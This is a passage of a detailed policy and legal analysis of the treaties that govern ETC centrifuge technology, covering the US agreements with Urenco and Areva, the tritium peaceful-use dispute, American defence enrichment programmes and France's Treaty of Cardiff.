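| | Washington Agreement, 1992 | Paris Agreement, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the Technology Guide | Urenco | The four governments, through ETC and, where appropriate, Urenco or Areva |
| Classifier | Needs NRC approval | Needs NRC approval and American citizenship |
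| Data that proves to be new | The US withholds it, "if Urenco has not already had access to it" | The US withholds it, with no such exception |
| Rival companies | No provision | French nationals at ETC may not see data that is new to Areva, and British, German and Dutch nationals at ETC may not see data that is new to Urenco |

The exception in the 1992 text reflects the possibility, recognized in both annexes, that European engineers at the plant may see a reading before the classifier does. The audit has a similar weakness, because it examines data that has already gone abroad. The 2011 text omits the exception, which makes the rule stricter on paper, but the US government still cannot withhold a reading that the engineers have already seen.

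An invented example shows how the 2011 procedure would handle an odd reading. Suppose a plant's guide gives the vibration of a certain centrifuge as 4 to 6 on average and 2 to 9 at the extremes. One machine reads 8, which is unusual but within the full range, so the classifier lets the reading go to ETC's engineers in Europe. A second machine reads 14 and then breaks. ETC wants that figure because it has to find out what went wrong. But 14 is outside the guide's range, so the classifier refers it to the US government, whose experts think it may be new.

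The Americans can now tell the European governments that a machine has vibrated beyond the guide's limits, but not by how much. The US government releases the reading if ETC finds a record of an old test in which a prototype reached 16 and the government accepts it as proof. With that record, the Europeans can also ask to extend the guide to 16, so that the classifier can pass a similar reading next time. If ETC has no record of anything above 9, the reading stays in the United States and ETC, which designed the machine, does not learn exactly how it failed, although an ETC technician at the plant may have read the number off a screen.

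Both annexes call the appearance of new data "a remote possibility". That was reasonable when Urenco had decades of experience in Europe and no plant in America. It becomes less certain as the Eunice plant grows, because a rare fault is more likely to appear first where the most machines are running. The procedure also gives the suppliers a reason to write their guide as broadly as they can, and the only check on this is the American review of the evidence behind the guide.

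### Retransfer, classification and loss

Under Article VI of the Paris Agreement, centrifuge technology that came to the United States from Britain, Germany or the Netherlands may leave only for one of those three countries, and technology that came from France may go back only to France. Restricted Data from the plant may go to the four European countries through the annex procedure. They may share it with each other on the same conditions, but they need written American consent to pass it to anyone else. The Washington Agreement is less strict, since it allows centrifuge technology to go to any of its parties.

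Nuclear material is easier to export than technology, because a plant that could not sell abroad would lose much of its value. The receiving government must give assurances at least as strong as those in the agreement on peaceful use, international inspection, physical protection and re-export. In the 1992 minute, the parties listed 18 countries, Taiwan and the members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, as eligible to receive material from the plant. The United States may add others by notifying the three governments, so the suppliers cannot veto new customers.

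Under Article VIII of the Paris Agreement, American officials may classify European information more strictly than the Europeans do, but they need the consent of the body that represents the four governments' security authorities to reduce its protection below the European level. Under Article IX, a person needs clearance at "Confidential" or higher from their own government and approval from the American or European agency before seeing any of it. People from other countries may see Restricted Data from the plant only if all five governments agree.

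Article X requires the NRC to inform the Europeans without delay if secret information leaks in the United States. The Washington Agreement contains the same duty, which in 1992 bound only the Americans. In 2011 the Europeans agreed to report leaks in return, but only of secrets that originated in the United States. They need not tell the Americans if somebody steals their own centrifuge design in Europe, which is a notable gap given how late Britain learned of the Khan affair.

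As under the Treaty of Almelo, the country where a leak happens is solely responsible for investigating and prosecuting it. The other side can give the prosecutors information and is entitled to be told the result, but it cannot send its own investigators.

International inspection also depends largely on the host. The United States is a recognised nuclear-weapon state, and both agreements require it to add the plant to a list of American facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency may inspect. Under the 1992 minute, Washington would also warn the three governments before moving material from the plant to an American site not on the list, and they could then ask for consultations. Article III of both agreements limits the technology, the plant and its products to "peaceful, non-explosive purposes", though governments and companies have disagreed about whether this permits fuel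 for reactors that make tritium for warheads.

### Duties that outlast the agreements

The Paris Agreement runs for 30 years, until January 2042. It then renews automatically for 15 years at a time unless the United States, France or the three Almelo governments give a year's notice. If a European party wants to leave, the remaining parties can agree in writing to continue without it.

The Washington Agreement also runs for 30 years, but its text provides for only one extension, of 15 years. Germany did not approve the agreement until October 1994, so the first term cannot have ended before late 2024. If the parties use the extension and make no further arrangement, the agreement will expire around 2040 or somewhat later. The last cascades of the new plant at Eunice are not due until 2036, so they would operate for most of their lives after the agreement expired.

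The suppliers made sure that the United States cannot escape its promises by letting the agreements expire while it keeps the machines. Under Article XIV of both agreements, the duties on peaceful use, inspection, physical protection, retransfer, classification, leaks and commercial use continue after expiry for as long as any of the technology, material, equipment or components remain in the United States or under its control anywhere, or until the parties agree that these are no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity.

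This clause may matter even for centrifuges that no longer work, because someone could still learn their materials and dimensions by examining them. Urenco USA will start refurbishing its older cascades in 2027 and is constructing a building to store the old centrifuges until it can dispose of them, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *Uranium Enrichment Facility Finishes Additional Expansion in New Mexico*. The duties continue to apply while the centrifuges are in storage.

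The suppliers' rights are less secure, because Article II, which entitles them to see data from the plant, would not survive if the Washington Agreement lapsed. The American duties would continue, but Urenco might have to negotiate again for access to the plant's Restricted Data.

The agreements also contain few means of enforcement. A supplier that suspects a breach may ask for consultations, but neither text provides for arbitration or penalties, and neither gives the Europeans a right to shut down the plant or take back the machines. Their main leverage is still ETC's control over replacements and expansion, which matters more if the plant's operator wants to expand than if it only wants to keep the existing machines running.

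### The plants that Areva and Orano planned

When the five governments signed the Paris Agreement, Areva was planning a centrifuge plant called Eagle Rock near Idaho Falls, Idaho. It never built the plant, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026). As a result, no plant has yet operated under the 2011 terms. The terms show what the governments were willing to accept, but nobody has tested the revised procedure in practice.

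Orano, which took over Areva's enrichment business, has since revived the idea at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The new plant, Project Ike, would be its first enrichment plant abroad, as Reuters reported in *France's Orano Wins $900 Million US Funding for Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2026). Orano estimates the total cost at nearly $5 billion, and the US Department of Energy has awarded $900 million toward it. The Paris Agreement covers Areva's legal successors, so it should apply to Orano without a new treaty.

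Orano confirmed in Tomorrow's World Today's *US Uranium Enrichment Facility Accepted For an Accelerated Review* that the plant would use the same ETC centrifuges it runs in France. This should make the Technology Guide easier to write, since Orano has some 15 years of operating records. Orano has applied for permission to enrich uranium up to 8% uranium-235 and to re-enrich depleted uranium from earlier enrichment.

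The NRC accepted the application in May 2026 and intended to finish its review by the end of April 2027. Orano then asked for more time to answer the regulator's questions, and the expected date is now June 2027, as World Nuclear News reported in *NRC extends Project Ike review timetable* (2026). The NRC had agreed to a fast review partly because it expected the plant to resemble Eagle Rock, but it now thinks the two are less alike than it expected. It also wants more information about the structural design. Orano says the delay will not affect its plan to start enriching in 2031, when the Paris Agreement would have about 11 years of its first term left.

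The American government is also supporting alternatives to European machines. In the same round of funding, the Department of Energy gave $900 million each to two American companies, Centrus Energy and General Matter.

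## The dispute over using New Mexico uranium for tritium

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an electricity company owned by the US government, has contracts to buy enrichment from Urenco's plant at Eunice. It also makes tritium for American nuclear warheads in some of its reactors. Article III of the 1992 Washington Agreement restricts the plant's uranium to peaceful purposes. Urenco believes the agreement still allows TVA to use this uranium as fuel in the reactors that make tritium, and says the three European governments raised no objection. The US Department of Energy refuses to allow this, and is planning American enrichment plants for defence instead.

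### How power reactors make tritium

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen. *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility* (Garvey, 2012), a legal memorandum from the Congressional Research Service, explained that every American warhead uses tritium to increase the force of the explosion. In the first stage of the weapon, tritium fuses with deuterium, another form of hydrogen, and the reaction releases neutrons that split more of the plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

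Tritium decays by about 5.5% a year, so the warheads need regular refills. The Department of Energy shut its last tritium reactor in 1988 over safety concerns and then recovered the gas from dismantled warheads. In 1999 it agreed to pay TVA about $1.5 billion over 35 years to make tritium in commercial reactors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recounts this history in *Interagency Review Needed to Update U.S. Position on Enriched Uranium* (2014).

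Most American power reactors contain rods of boron that absorb surplus neutrons. To produce tritium, TVA replaces some of these with rods containing lithium, some of which turns into tritium when it absorbs neutrons. After about 18 months TVA removes the rods, and a government plant in South Carolina extracts the tritium. The enriched uranium never enters a weapon. It supplies the neutrons that make the tritium, and its heat generates electricity for ordinary customers.

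### Two readings of Article III

Under Article III, the Eunice plant and the material it produces "shall only be used for peaceful, non-explosive purposes". One clause covers any "special nuclear material" made with the European technology, which includes the plant's enriched uranium. Another covers "any special nuclear material produced through the use of such special nuclear material", which in practice means plutonium formed in a reactor. The agreement's definition of special nuclear material includes plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, but not tritium, which American law classes as a byproduct.

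On the broad reading that Garvey described, the restriction covers any eventual use of the uranium, however indirect. Using the uranium to help make tritium for a warhead therefore counts as using it for a weapon, whatever tritium's legal category. The best support for this reading is the word "only". TVA's reactors exist mainly to generate electricity, but the agreement requires more than a mainly peaceful use.

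The plutonium clause is hard to explain under the broad reading. Courts assume that every clause of a treaty has some effect, but a restriction that already covered every indirect use of the uranium would cover plutonium without a separate clause. The broad reading could also restrict too much. A power station using Eunice uranium might breach the agreement if some of its electricity reached a military base. GAO pointed out that, under this reading, uranium enriched with electricity from restricted fuel would itself be restricted.

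On the narrow reading, the agreement stops the plant from making uranium for bombs and stops anyone from extracting plutonium from its fuel for bombs, but does not restrict the reactor's other products. This reading gives both clauses a purpose. It also fits the difference in wording between this agreement and a 1999 agreement between the United States and Australia on laser enrichment. The 1999 agreement bars "any military purpose" and expressly covers byproducts, and the White House told Congress that it ruled out making tritium. Governments therefore knew how to write such a ban, though a 1999 text is limited evidence of what the drafters meant in 1992.

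The narrow reading conflicts with what the Department of Energy has said and done for years. American courts give "great weight" to the government's interpretation of its own agreements, and international law also takes account of how the parties apply a treaty. The narrow reading also has a textual problem. Even if the tritium is free of restrictions, the uranium is still restricted, and using it as fuel beside lithium rods to make tritium looks like a military use. The plutonium clause adds a restriction on one product of the fuel but does not clearly permit a military use of the fuel itself, and the drafters may have added it only for emphasis.

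Garvey did not choose between the readings. The broad reading fits the word "only" better, and the narrow reading makes better sense of the two clauses together. Neither the text nor any court decision settles which is correct.

An official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the warheads, also relied on a separate 1996 agreement between the United States and Euratom, which bars "any military purpose". An attached minute confirms that the public grid may supply a military base. The parties would hardly have needed that minute unless they thought the ban might otherwise extend to electricity, so it supports a broad reading of the ban. But the agreement covers only certain kinds of equipment, and the State Department told GAO that the parties had never added enrichment technology to the list. The agreement therefore probably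 does not apply to Eunice.

### Urenco's argument for the narrow reading

Urenco's American subsidiary signed contracts with TVA in 2006 and 2010. In May 2008 its lawyers wrote to NNSA that the Washington Agreement did not prevent TVA from using the fuel in reactors that make tritium, because tritium is a byproduct and not special nuclear material. According to the same letter, Urenco's managers had raised the question with the Joint Committee of the three Almelo governments in July 2005. The committee confirmed that the enriched uranium was for peaceful purposes only. It also discussed the fact that TVA would use the uranium mainly for electricity, and that any tritium would be a byproduct. It placed no restriction on the contract and did not distinguish between TVA's reactors.

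The point about electricity is weak because the agreement says "only", not "mainly". The committee's response matters more because its members represent the governments that the clause protects. If the account is accurate, the suppliers knew about the tritium and let the sale go ahead. But the account comes from the company, and governments that do not object to a contract have not necessarily agreed on what a treaty means. State Department officials told GAO that a private company's view carries no weight in interpreting an agreement between governments.

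A Urenco official said in 2011 that the company did not object to TVA using its uranium to make tritium, but that American policy would not allow it (Holt and Nikitin, 2012, *Potential sources of nuclear fuel for tritium production*). The United States, as host, was now applying the restriction more strictly than its suppliers had asked.

### Why the Energy Department refused

The department requires "unobligated" uranium for tritium production, meaning that no promise to another country limits the uranium, or the technology used to process it, to peaceful use. In practice, the uranium must be mined in the United States and enriched in American machines.

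Officials have given both legal and policy reasons for the rule. The legal reasons are hard to assess because GAO found no public interpretation of how the Washington Agreement applies to tritium. Garvey could not tell whether the department was following a legal requirement, a policy or an informal understanding with other governments.

The policy reasons are clearer. The United States puts peaceful-use conditions on the nuclear material and equipment it exports. If it made tritium for weapons with uranium that carried a similar European condition, its customers could claim the right to do the same with American material. The US agreement with India expressly forbids such use. NNSA officials also feared that the European governments might ask for concessions in return, such as weaker rules on guarding nuclear material. State Department officials said that a nuclear-weapon state should ideally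 not depend on a foreign company for its defence needs.

The rule was easy to follow when the government adopted it. A review by several departments recommended it in 1998 on the assumption that there were "ample supplies" of unrestricted American fuel. These came from USEC, a former government corporation that ran the old diffusion plants. USEC stopped enriching in May 2013 and filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. GAO then recommended that the government either confirm the rule or commit to studying other sources. The department neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and the rule was still in force when GAO revisited the subject in *Nuclear Fuel* (2026).

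### Stockpiles, swaps and down-blending

The government has avoided a shortage so far by managing its stock of unobligated uranium. In 2012, the Department of Energy arranged for USEC to enrich depleted uranium from American sources, shortly before the company's last plant closed. The enriched uranium was expected to fuel one tritium reactor for up to 15 years.

The department has also swapped obligations. In a swap, the owner of unobligated uranium takes on the obligation attached to the same amount of similar uranium elsewhere, which then becomes unobligated. Only the inventory records change, and no uranium moves. Uranium that came with a foreign obligation can therefore legally go into a tritium reactor once the obligation has moved to another batch. The rule ensures that the United States uses no more uranium for weapons than it holds free of obligations, but it does not keep particular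 atoms out of the reactor.

The department has extended the supply further by down-blending, which mixes highly enriched uranium left over from the weapons programme with less enriched material to make reactor fuel. The United States also pledged never to use for military purposes the 174 tonnes of highly enriched uranium it declared surplus in 1994, so that material cannot be used for tritium. The pledge does not cover a further 200 tonnes released in 2005, but 160 of these are for naval reactors and only 20 are for down-blending to ordinary reactor fuel.

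In 2013 the department estimated that its stocks would last until the mid-2030s with one tritium reactor, or the mid-2020s with two. TVA now uses two, and GAO found in 2026 that supplies should still last until the early 2040s. Down-blending is due to finish in 2027, after which the tritium programme will depend on a fixed stock until new enrichment begins.

### American centrifuges for defence

NNSA expects to need 500,000 SWU a year for tritium fuel by the early 2040s, less than an eighth of the present capacity at Eunice. NNSA expects to need another 1.2 million SWU a year by the 2050s for the highly enriched fuel in submarines and aircraft carriers. It is developing two centrifuges to meet these needs.

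The large centrifuge is based on a design that the department tested at Piketon, Ohio, in the 1980s. USEC spent $2.5 billion developing it. A demonstration with 120 machines had reliability problems in 2015. USEC's successor, Centrus, blames a part that it says it has since fixed. The machines are about 12 metres tall, and NNSA's figures imply that each produces more than 400 SWU a year, over four times the output of Urenco's machines in 2004. Sixteen of them have been making more highly enriched fuel for civilian reactors at Piketon. These sixteen cannot serve the weapons programme either, because their carbon fibre is restricted to peaceful use. Centrus says it has found an American-owned supplier.

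Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has been developing a smaller and simpler centrifuge since the mid-2010s. It has worked in the laboratory, but nobody has yet shown that it works in a plant. In September 2025 NNSA chose the engineering company BWXT to build and run a pilot plant at Erwin, Tennessee, under a contract NNSA valued at $1.5 billion. The factory where BWXT is developing ways to manufacture the centrifuges began operating in January 2026, according to the laboratory's *DUECE to restore US uranium enrichment capability*.

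| Plant | Machine | Planned start | Planned capacity, SWU a year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piketon, Ohio | Large | Fiscal year 2030 | About 100,000 with two cascades | Tritium fuel |
| Erwin, Tennessee | Small | 2035 | 50,000 | Tritium fuel, then naval fuel from about 2049 |
| Main production plant, site not settled | Either or both | Built in stages | About 1.5 million by the 2050s | Tritium fuel and material for naval fuel |

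NNSA estimates that the whole programme will cost $36.8 billion up to 2052 and $140 billion up to 2105, after adjusting for inflation. The longer estimate includes decades of operation and dismantling, and assumes that the main plant uses only small centrifuges, the most expensive option. GAO did not assess the reliability of the figures because NNSA still considered them preliminary. The figures also cover naval fuel, so they include more than the cost of refusing Urenco's uranium for tritium.

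### How far the use limit explains the programme

The United States is also expanding enrichment because it is losing Russian supply, which met about a fifth of American demand in 2024. Congress banned Russian imports from August 2024, with waivers possible until the end of 2027. But this loss does not explain why the defence plants must use American machines, since work on the small centrifuge began about a decade before the ban. The government was willing to fund Orano's planned plant, which will use European machines, to replace Russian fuel for power stations, but it accepts only American technology for weapons and naval fuel.

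The two programmes also have different customers. NNSA says that BWXT's machines will not enrich uranium for the commercial market, according to the American Nuclear Society's *BWXT’s Centrifuge Manufacturing Development Facility opens in Oak Ridge*. BWXT was slightly less definite in E&E News' *The race to develop American-made nuclear fuel*, saying that it would focus on the government but would be interested in commercial work if the opportunity arose.

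The use limit is therefore a cause of the defence programme, but American centrifuge development did not begin with it. The department was testing large centrifuges before Urenco proposed its plant in Louisiana. The tritium argument later helped to justify public support for USEC, including $150 million that the department requested for fiscal year 2013. Holt and Nikitin doubted some of the other reasons given for that support, such as the department's claim that the work would help to detect secret foreign programmes. USEC's machine did not resemble the designs that Khan's network had spread. The wish to rescue an American company may have mattered as much as the treaty.

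Even under the narrow reading, the government would eventually have needed its new plants, though it could have postponed them by perhaps a decade and made them smaller. That reading exempts tritium from the peaceful-use restriction but not the enriched uranium itself, so the uranium could not be used as fuel for warships. Naval fuel accounts for about 70% of the enrichment that NNSA expects to need.

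The suppliers also might not have been able to prevent the programme by relaxing their terms, since they apparently did not object to tritium production. Written permission would have removed the legal doubt, but not the American fear of setting a precedent or American reluctance to depend on a foreign company for weapons.

The American response has also been slow, despite decades of centrifuge research. If the current schedule holds, the first new unobligated enrichment will come 17 years after USEC's last plant closed. The United States can wait because it has a large stock of enriched uranium left from the Cold War. In the meantime, it continues to use the foreign-owned plant for civilian fuel, and that plant is expanding.

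## The plant in France and the Treaty of Cardiff

France relies on European centrifuges for all its enrichment, including fuel for its naval reactors, whereas the United States uses them only for civilian fuel. Areva, the state-controlled French nuclear company, bought half of the centrifuge maker ETC from Urenco, Areva's main European competitor. ETC supplied the machines for Areva's new plant, Georges Besse II, at Tricastin in the Rhône valley, and owns their design. France and the three Almelo states set the terms in the Treaty of Cardiff, which they signed on 12 July 2005.

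### An ageing plant and the options Areva rejected

Areva's only enrichment plant was the gaseous diffusion plant that its subsidiary Eurodif had run at Tricastin since the late 1970s. The plant was built to last 25 years. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, a report on the treaty for the French Senate, Pintat (2005) explained that maintenance had added at least ten years, but that the plant would be obsolete by about 2015. That deadline may have been flexible, since the European Commission noted that Areva had said publicly at various times that the plant could run into the early 2020s.

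The commercial pressure was more urgent. Electricity made up about 60% of Eurodif's production costs. Three of the four reactors at the neighbouring power station supplied only the enrichment plant, which used about 5% of France's nuclear electricity. By the Commission's figures, producing 7.5 million SWU a year takes almost 19 billion kilowatt-hours by diffusion and less than 0.4 billion by centrifuge. Areva could not sell below the cost of its electricity without losing money on every unit, whereas Urenco still made a profit at that price. One German utility told the Commission that Urenco usually bid slightly below Areva, and the Russian supplier slightly below Urenco.

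Areva also had to show its customers that it would still be able to deliver in ten years. Remiller (2005) warned in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, the corresponding report for the National Assembly, that Areva would start losing contracts immediately if it could not promise a smooth change to a new plant.

Areva considered three processes. Another diffusion plant would have needed no research, but its electricity bill would have remained enormous. The Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state research body that controlled Areva, had worked for years on laser enrichment, which uses light to pick out uranium-235 atoms in a vapour. In July 2000 a panel of independent experts concluded that laser enrichment would not be competitive by the time Areva had to replace the old plant. The CEA kept its research results for possible later use.

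The third process was the centrifuge, which France did not have. Remiller explained that France had seen no use in joining the Almelo collaboration because at the end of the 1960s it was ahead in diffusion, then the more mature technology. The CEA stopped its centrifuge research in 1978. Areva and Urenco told the European Commission that a new French programme would take 10 to 15 years to reach industrial feasibility. The Commission thought that France could develop an adequate machine, alone or with a partner, but was extremely unlikely to match the one Urenco had been improving for more than thirty years.

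Areva also held talks with the Japanese enrichment company JNFL, but chose Urenco because a joint venture was "by far the most economic, the least risky and the quickest solution".

The estimate of 10 to 15 years came from two companies that wanted approval for their deal, but later events in the United States support it. USEC resumed centrifuge research in 1998 and expected to have a working plant in 2008. It had spent $2.5 billion and still had no working plant when it filed for bankruptcy in 2014. France might have done better, but Areva would have risked its whole enrichment business by relying on that.

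Some French politicians found the purchase humiliating. When the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee discussed the treaty, the deputy Guy Lengagne said it showed that other countries had overtaken France, and asked why the CEA had failed to develop the technology itself. The chairman, Édouard Balladur, replied that the Americans were no further ahead. Remiller defended the purchase as the most rational choice in a competitive market.

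### What Areva bought

Areva and Urenco signed their contracts on 24 November 2003. Urenco moved its centrifuge factories, patents, know-how and specialist staff into ETC and agreed to sell Areva half of the shares. Urenco remained ETC's sole owner until 2006. ETC does the research, makes the centrifuges and sells them to its two parents, which compete with each other to sell enrichment. Each parent appoints the same number of directors. ETC alone holds the technology. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), it "owns and controls" all the classified and proprietary know-how that Urenco uses.

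The European Commission reported that Urenco was willing to equip a competitor because it wanted a return on its past investment, partly from selling shares in ETC and partly from gaining a new customer for ETC. Areva would be a large customer, since it planned a plant of 7.5 million SWU a year when Urenco's entire capacity was about 6 million. By supplying the centrifuges, Urenco gave up the chance that high costs would eventually drive Areva out of the market.

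Areva expected Georges Besse II to cost about €3 billion over about ten years, or around €400 per SWU of annual capacity. According to Pintat, more than half of this was for centrifuge cascades from ETC. The rest, about €100 million a year for ten years, was for civil engineering and other equipment. On those figures, the cascades could have cost as much as €2 billion.

The price of the half-share in ETC was confidential, but Areva's accounts recorded an advance of €150 million in 2003. Areva also agreed to pay ETC for the centrifuges it received, plus a royalty based on their production capacity. As half-owner of ETC, however, it was entitled to half of any profit ETC made from these payments.

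### The European Commission's objections

Areva and Urenco together supplied about 80% of the enrichment that European utilities bought. The European Commission had to decide whether they would still compete if they shared a centrifuge supplier. It approved the deal on 6 October 2004, after the companies changed it.

Its main objection was that Urenco and Areva could each stop the other from expanding. Under the original contracts, ETC's board had to agree unanimously on the budget, large investments and any new sale of machines to a parent. The directors appointed by either company could therefore have refused the other's orders.

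This power mattered more than it would in most industries, because a centrifuge plant can raise its output only slightly without new machines. Centrifuges are designed to spin continuously for their whole working lives without maintenance, and stopping and restarting them can damage them. They are also expensive to buy and cheap to run, so owners have a strong incentive to use them fully. Urenco's plants were already operating at 90 to 100% of capacity. Whoever controlled orders for new machines therefore came close to controlling the amount of enrichment on the market.

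Restricting supply would also have been profitable. Most customers told the Commission that they would reduce their orders by only 2% if prices rose by 5%, so a 2% cut in supply could raise prices by about 5%. The suppliers' revenue would rise by almost 3%, since 0.98 × 1.05 = 1.029, and they would also save the cost of the machines they had not bought. This calculation ignores stocks and imports, which would reduce the effect. But European policy kept Russian suppliers to about a fifth of the market, and the Commission did not expect imports to prevent a price rise.

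The Commission also worried about confidential information, because the number of centrifuges a company orders reveals a good deal about its plans. The companies had proposed confidentiality rules, but some ETC directors would also sit on the boards of the parent companies. The Commission considered it "inconceivable" that these directors could forget what they had learned at ETC when they returned to their other jobs.

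Areva and Urenco made three commitments to answer these objections. The first moved most decisions about new machines from ETC's board to its executives, who may not have contracts with either parent. The executives now decide whether to accept a parent's order, and they must judge it by ETC's own commercial interests. An order goes to the board only if its terms are unusual or if fulfilling it would require ETC to invest more than a confidential amount, which is below €20 million.

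The second commitment was a stronger firewall. ETC's directors must not have commercial responsibility for enrichment at the company that appointed them. They may receive commercially sensitive information only when their board duties require it, and they must not pass it on. ETC's auditors check compliance with the main rules on orders and information every year.

Under the third, both companies give the terms of their enrichment contracts, including prices, to the Euratom Supply Agency, which must approve nuclear fuel contracts in the European Union. If prices look suspicious, the agency can allow more Russian uranium into the market.

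These commitments protect Areva from a veto by a competitor, but not from one by the governments. New supply contracts remain conditional on any required approval from the government committees that supervise Urenco and ETC, and the shareholders kept the right to use their votes at ETC to carry out those committees' decisions. The Commission accepted this as necessary for non-proliferation, so Areva needed a treaty to protect it against the governments.

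### The Treaty of Cardiff

France could have joined the Treaty of Almelo, but Remiller explained that the treaty would have needed heavy revision because some of its clauses did not suit the arrangement between Areva and Urenco. The parties instead wrote the separate Treaty of Cardiff, which closely follows the Treaty of Almelo. France therefore has no vote on the committee that oversees Urenco, but it has an equal vote on the committee that oversees ETC.

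The companies' contracts were due to lapse if the treaty was not in force by 31 December 2005, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant l’approbation de l’accord entre les Gouvernements* (2005). The treaty took effect on 1 July 2006, so the companies must have extended or waived the deadline. The treaty's full text is in the UK Government's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007).

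Under Article II(6), nothing in the Treaty of Cardiff may hinder the "entitlement" of Urenco and Areva to centrifuges from ETC, in whatever quantities they certify that they need. Each buyer therefore decides how many machines are necessary. But the entitlement comes from the companies' contracts, and the article does not itself oblige ETC to deliver by a certain date or at a certain price. Under Article II(5), the governments must facilitate ETC's activities and may not support any initiative that would impede them.

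Article II(7) also bars ETC from discriminating between customers or plants within the four countries. Without this rule, ETC could have kept its newest machines for Urenco and sold older ones to Areva. The rule does not cover Urenco's plant in New Mexico.

Article II(2) to (4) follows the Almelo rule on rival research. The governments and the two companies must offer any commercial centrifuge project to ETC first. If ETC turns the project down, they must still offer ETC the results before using them. France therefore gave up the option of quietly developing its own commercial centrifuge while using ETC's. The restriction covers only centrifuges, so France remained free to return to laser enrichment.

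ETC owns all rights that arise from its own research, and Article II(10) requires the governments to help it obtain any centrifuge technology that originates in a plant using its machines. ETC can learn from operations at Tricastin without the elaborate screening that applies to data from New Mexico.

Article III of the Treaty of Cardiff creates a Quadripartite Committee that works like Almelo's Joint Committee. It can give ETC binding instructions, and each of the four governments has a veto. ETC needs the committee's approval for changes of ownership, for the location of its factories and for any transfer or licence of centrifuge technology outside the four countries. France can therefore block the export of a technology whose design it does not hold, while the United States has no comparable power over the machines in New Mexico.

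Article IV of the Treaty of Cardiff repeats Almelo's ban on helping states without nuclear weapons to acquire them. France also promises that no plant on its territory using ETC's technology will produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear explosives. Article V places these plants permanently under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

In a side letter from the same day as the treaty, the governments confirm that the French plants will produce only uranium enriched to less than 20%. This limit is stricter and clearer than the one in the treaty because it applies whatever the purpose of the uranium. The letter is included in a copy of the treaty circulated by Smith, an official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (*Cardiff Agreement*, 2007).

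The letter is weaker than the treaty on inspections. It requires commercial plants in France to stay on the list of facilities that the IAEA may choose to inspect. The governments also promise their "best endeavours" to secure safeguards equivalent to those at Urenco's European plants. The letter reflects France's status as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, which is not subject to the compulsory inspections that apply in Germany and the Netherlands.

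**Disputes.** Article XII lets any government take a dispute to binding arbitration if negotiations fail, an option the agreements with the United States do not provide. However, another government can block the arbitration by objecting on security grounds. This exception could cover many of the most likely disputes, since almost everything about the machines is secret.

Under Article XIV, the treaty runs for 30 years, until mid-2036, and can end earlier only if all four governments agree. It then renews automatically for ten years at a time, and a government that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice before a renewal. The fixed term binds the suppliers as well as France, and it gave Areva decades of legal security for a plant it expected to spend ten years building.

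As under the Treaty of Almelo, the duties on peaceful use, inspection and secrecy continue after a country withdraws. The protection of supply in Article II(6) is not on the list of surviving clauses. If France left in 2036, it would keep its machines and these duties, but would have to rely on the company contracts and its half of ETC to get new machines.

### What the French may know about the machines

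Accounts of the deal appear to differ on how much Areva would learn. The trade press reported that Areva would not see inside the machines. Pintat wrote that ETC would make available all the information, processes and know-how needed to design, build and operate the new plant. The European Commission described the deal as a transfer of centrifuge technology to Areva, and one of the contracts was called the Technology Transfer Agreement.

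The accounts are compatible if the know-how concerns the plant rather than the centrifuge. An operator has to know how to arrange the machines in cascades, supply them with gas and respond when something goes wrong, but not how to manufacture a rotor, which another country would need to know to build its own centrifuges. Pintat's description supports this reading. Areva received a non-exclusive licence to use the technology, which he expressly distinguished from a transfer of the technology, and ETC remained the only owner.

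The secrecy rules in the treaty apply to people more than to companies. Article VII(2) requires the governments to ensure that ETC's shareholders do not gain access to classified information "by reason of such shareholding". Areva owns half of ETC, but this does not entitle Areva's managers to see the centrifuge design. The clause does not prevent an Areva employee from getting access for another reason, such as work at the plant.

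Under Annex II, a person needs clearance from the relevant national agency and a "need to know" to see information classified as "Confidential" or higher. French citizens qualify on the same terms as British, Dutch and German citizens, while citizens of other countries also need the agreement of the Quadripartite Committee. According to Remiller, the French agency handles the clearance of French nationals who work on the project. ETC can also employ French specialists, and the 2011 agreement with the United States contains rules for French nationals there.

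The treaty also restricts the French government, which needs some classified information to supervise ETC and investigate leaks. Under Article IX, France may use this information only for the purposes of the collaboration. In the side letter, France agreed to apply the secrecy standards that the three Almelo states already used.

| Recipient | Access | What ETC or the treaty withholds |
|---|---|---|
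| Areva as a shareholder | Financial reports and the matters that the board decides | Classified information, and most commercial information about Urenco |
| Areva as the plant's operator | The machines, and the know-how to design, build and run the plant | Ownership of the technology, and the know-how to make centrifuges |
| French citizens with clearance | Classified information that their work requires | Other classified information |
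| The French government | Information it needs for supervision and security | The right to use the information for any other purpose |

The weak point is the phrase "need to know", which the treaty does not define. An engineer investigating a broken centrifuge may have a good reason to ask about its materials or resonance frequencies. If ETC and the security agencies interpret the phrase generously, French staff could gradually learn much of the design. If they interpret it strictly, Areva may have to call in ETC for every serious fault. The contracts that might settle such cases are confidential.

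Urenco is formally in much the same position, but in practice it differs because its people developed the centrifuge. Urenco no longer held the design after the specialists moved to ETC, but its remaining staff kept the knowledge they already had.

### Why France accepted a black box

France wanted reliable fuel for its 58 power reactors, and it could get this without access to the centrifuge design. Pintat called enrichment capacity a decisive element of French energy independence, but he did not treat dependence on ETC's machines as a threat to that independence. His view makes sense because the machines at Tricastin would keep running through a dispute with the suppliers, giving France time to negotiate or look for another technology.

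The arrangement also put Areva on an equal footing with its competitor, Urenco. Both companies buy their centrifuges from ETC, neither owns the design directly, and each has half of the votes. Areva probably found this easier to accept than buying centrifuges from Urenco, which would have left it dependent on a rival that could see its orders and set the prices it paid.

France could obtain these terms because Areva brought cash and an order larger than all of Urenco's installed capacity, and Urenco could not be sure of another customer of that size. A small country with one or two reactors would have had much less to bargain with and might have received the machines without the votes.

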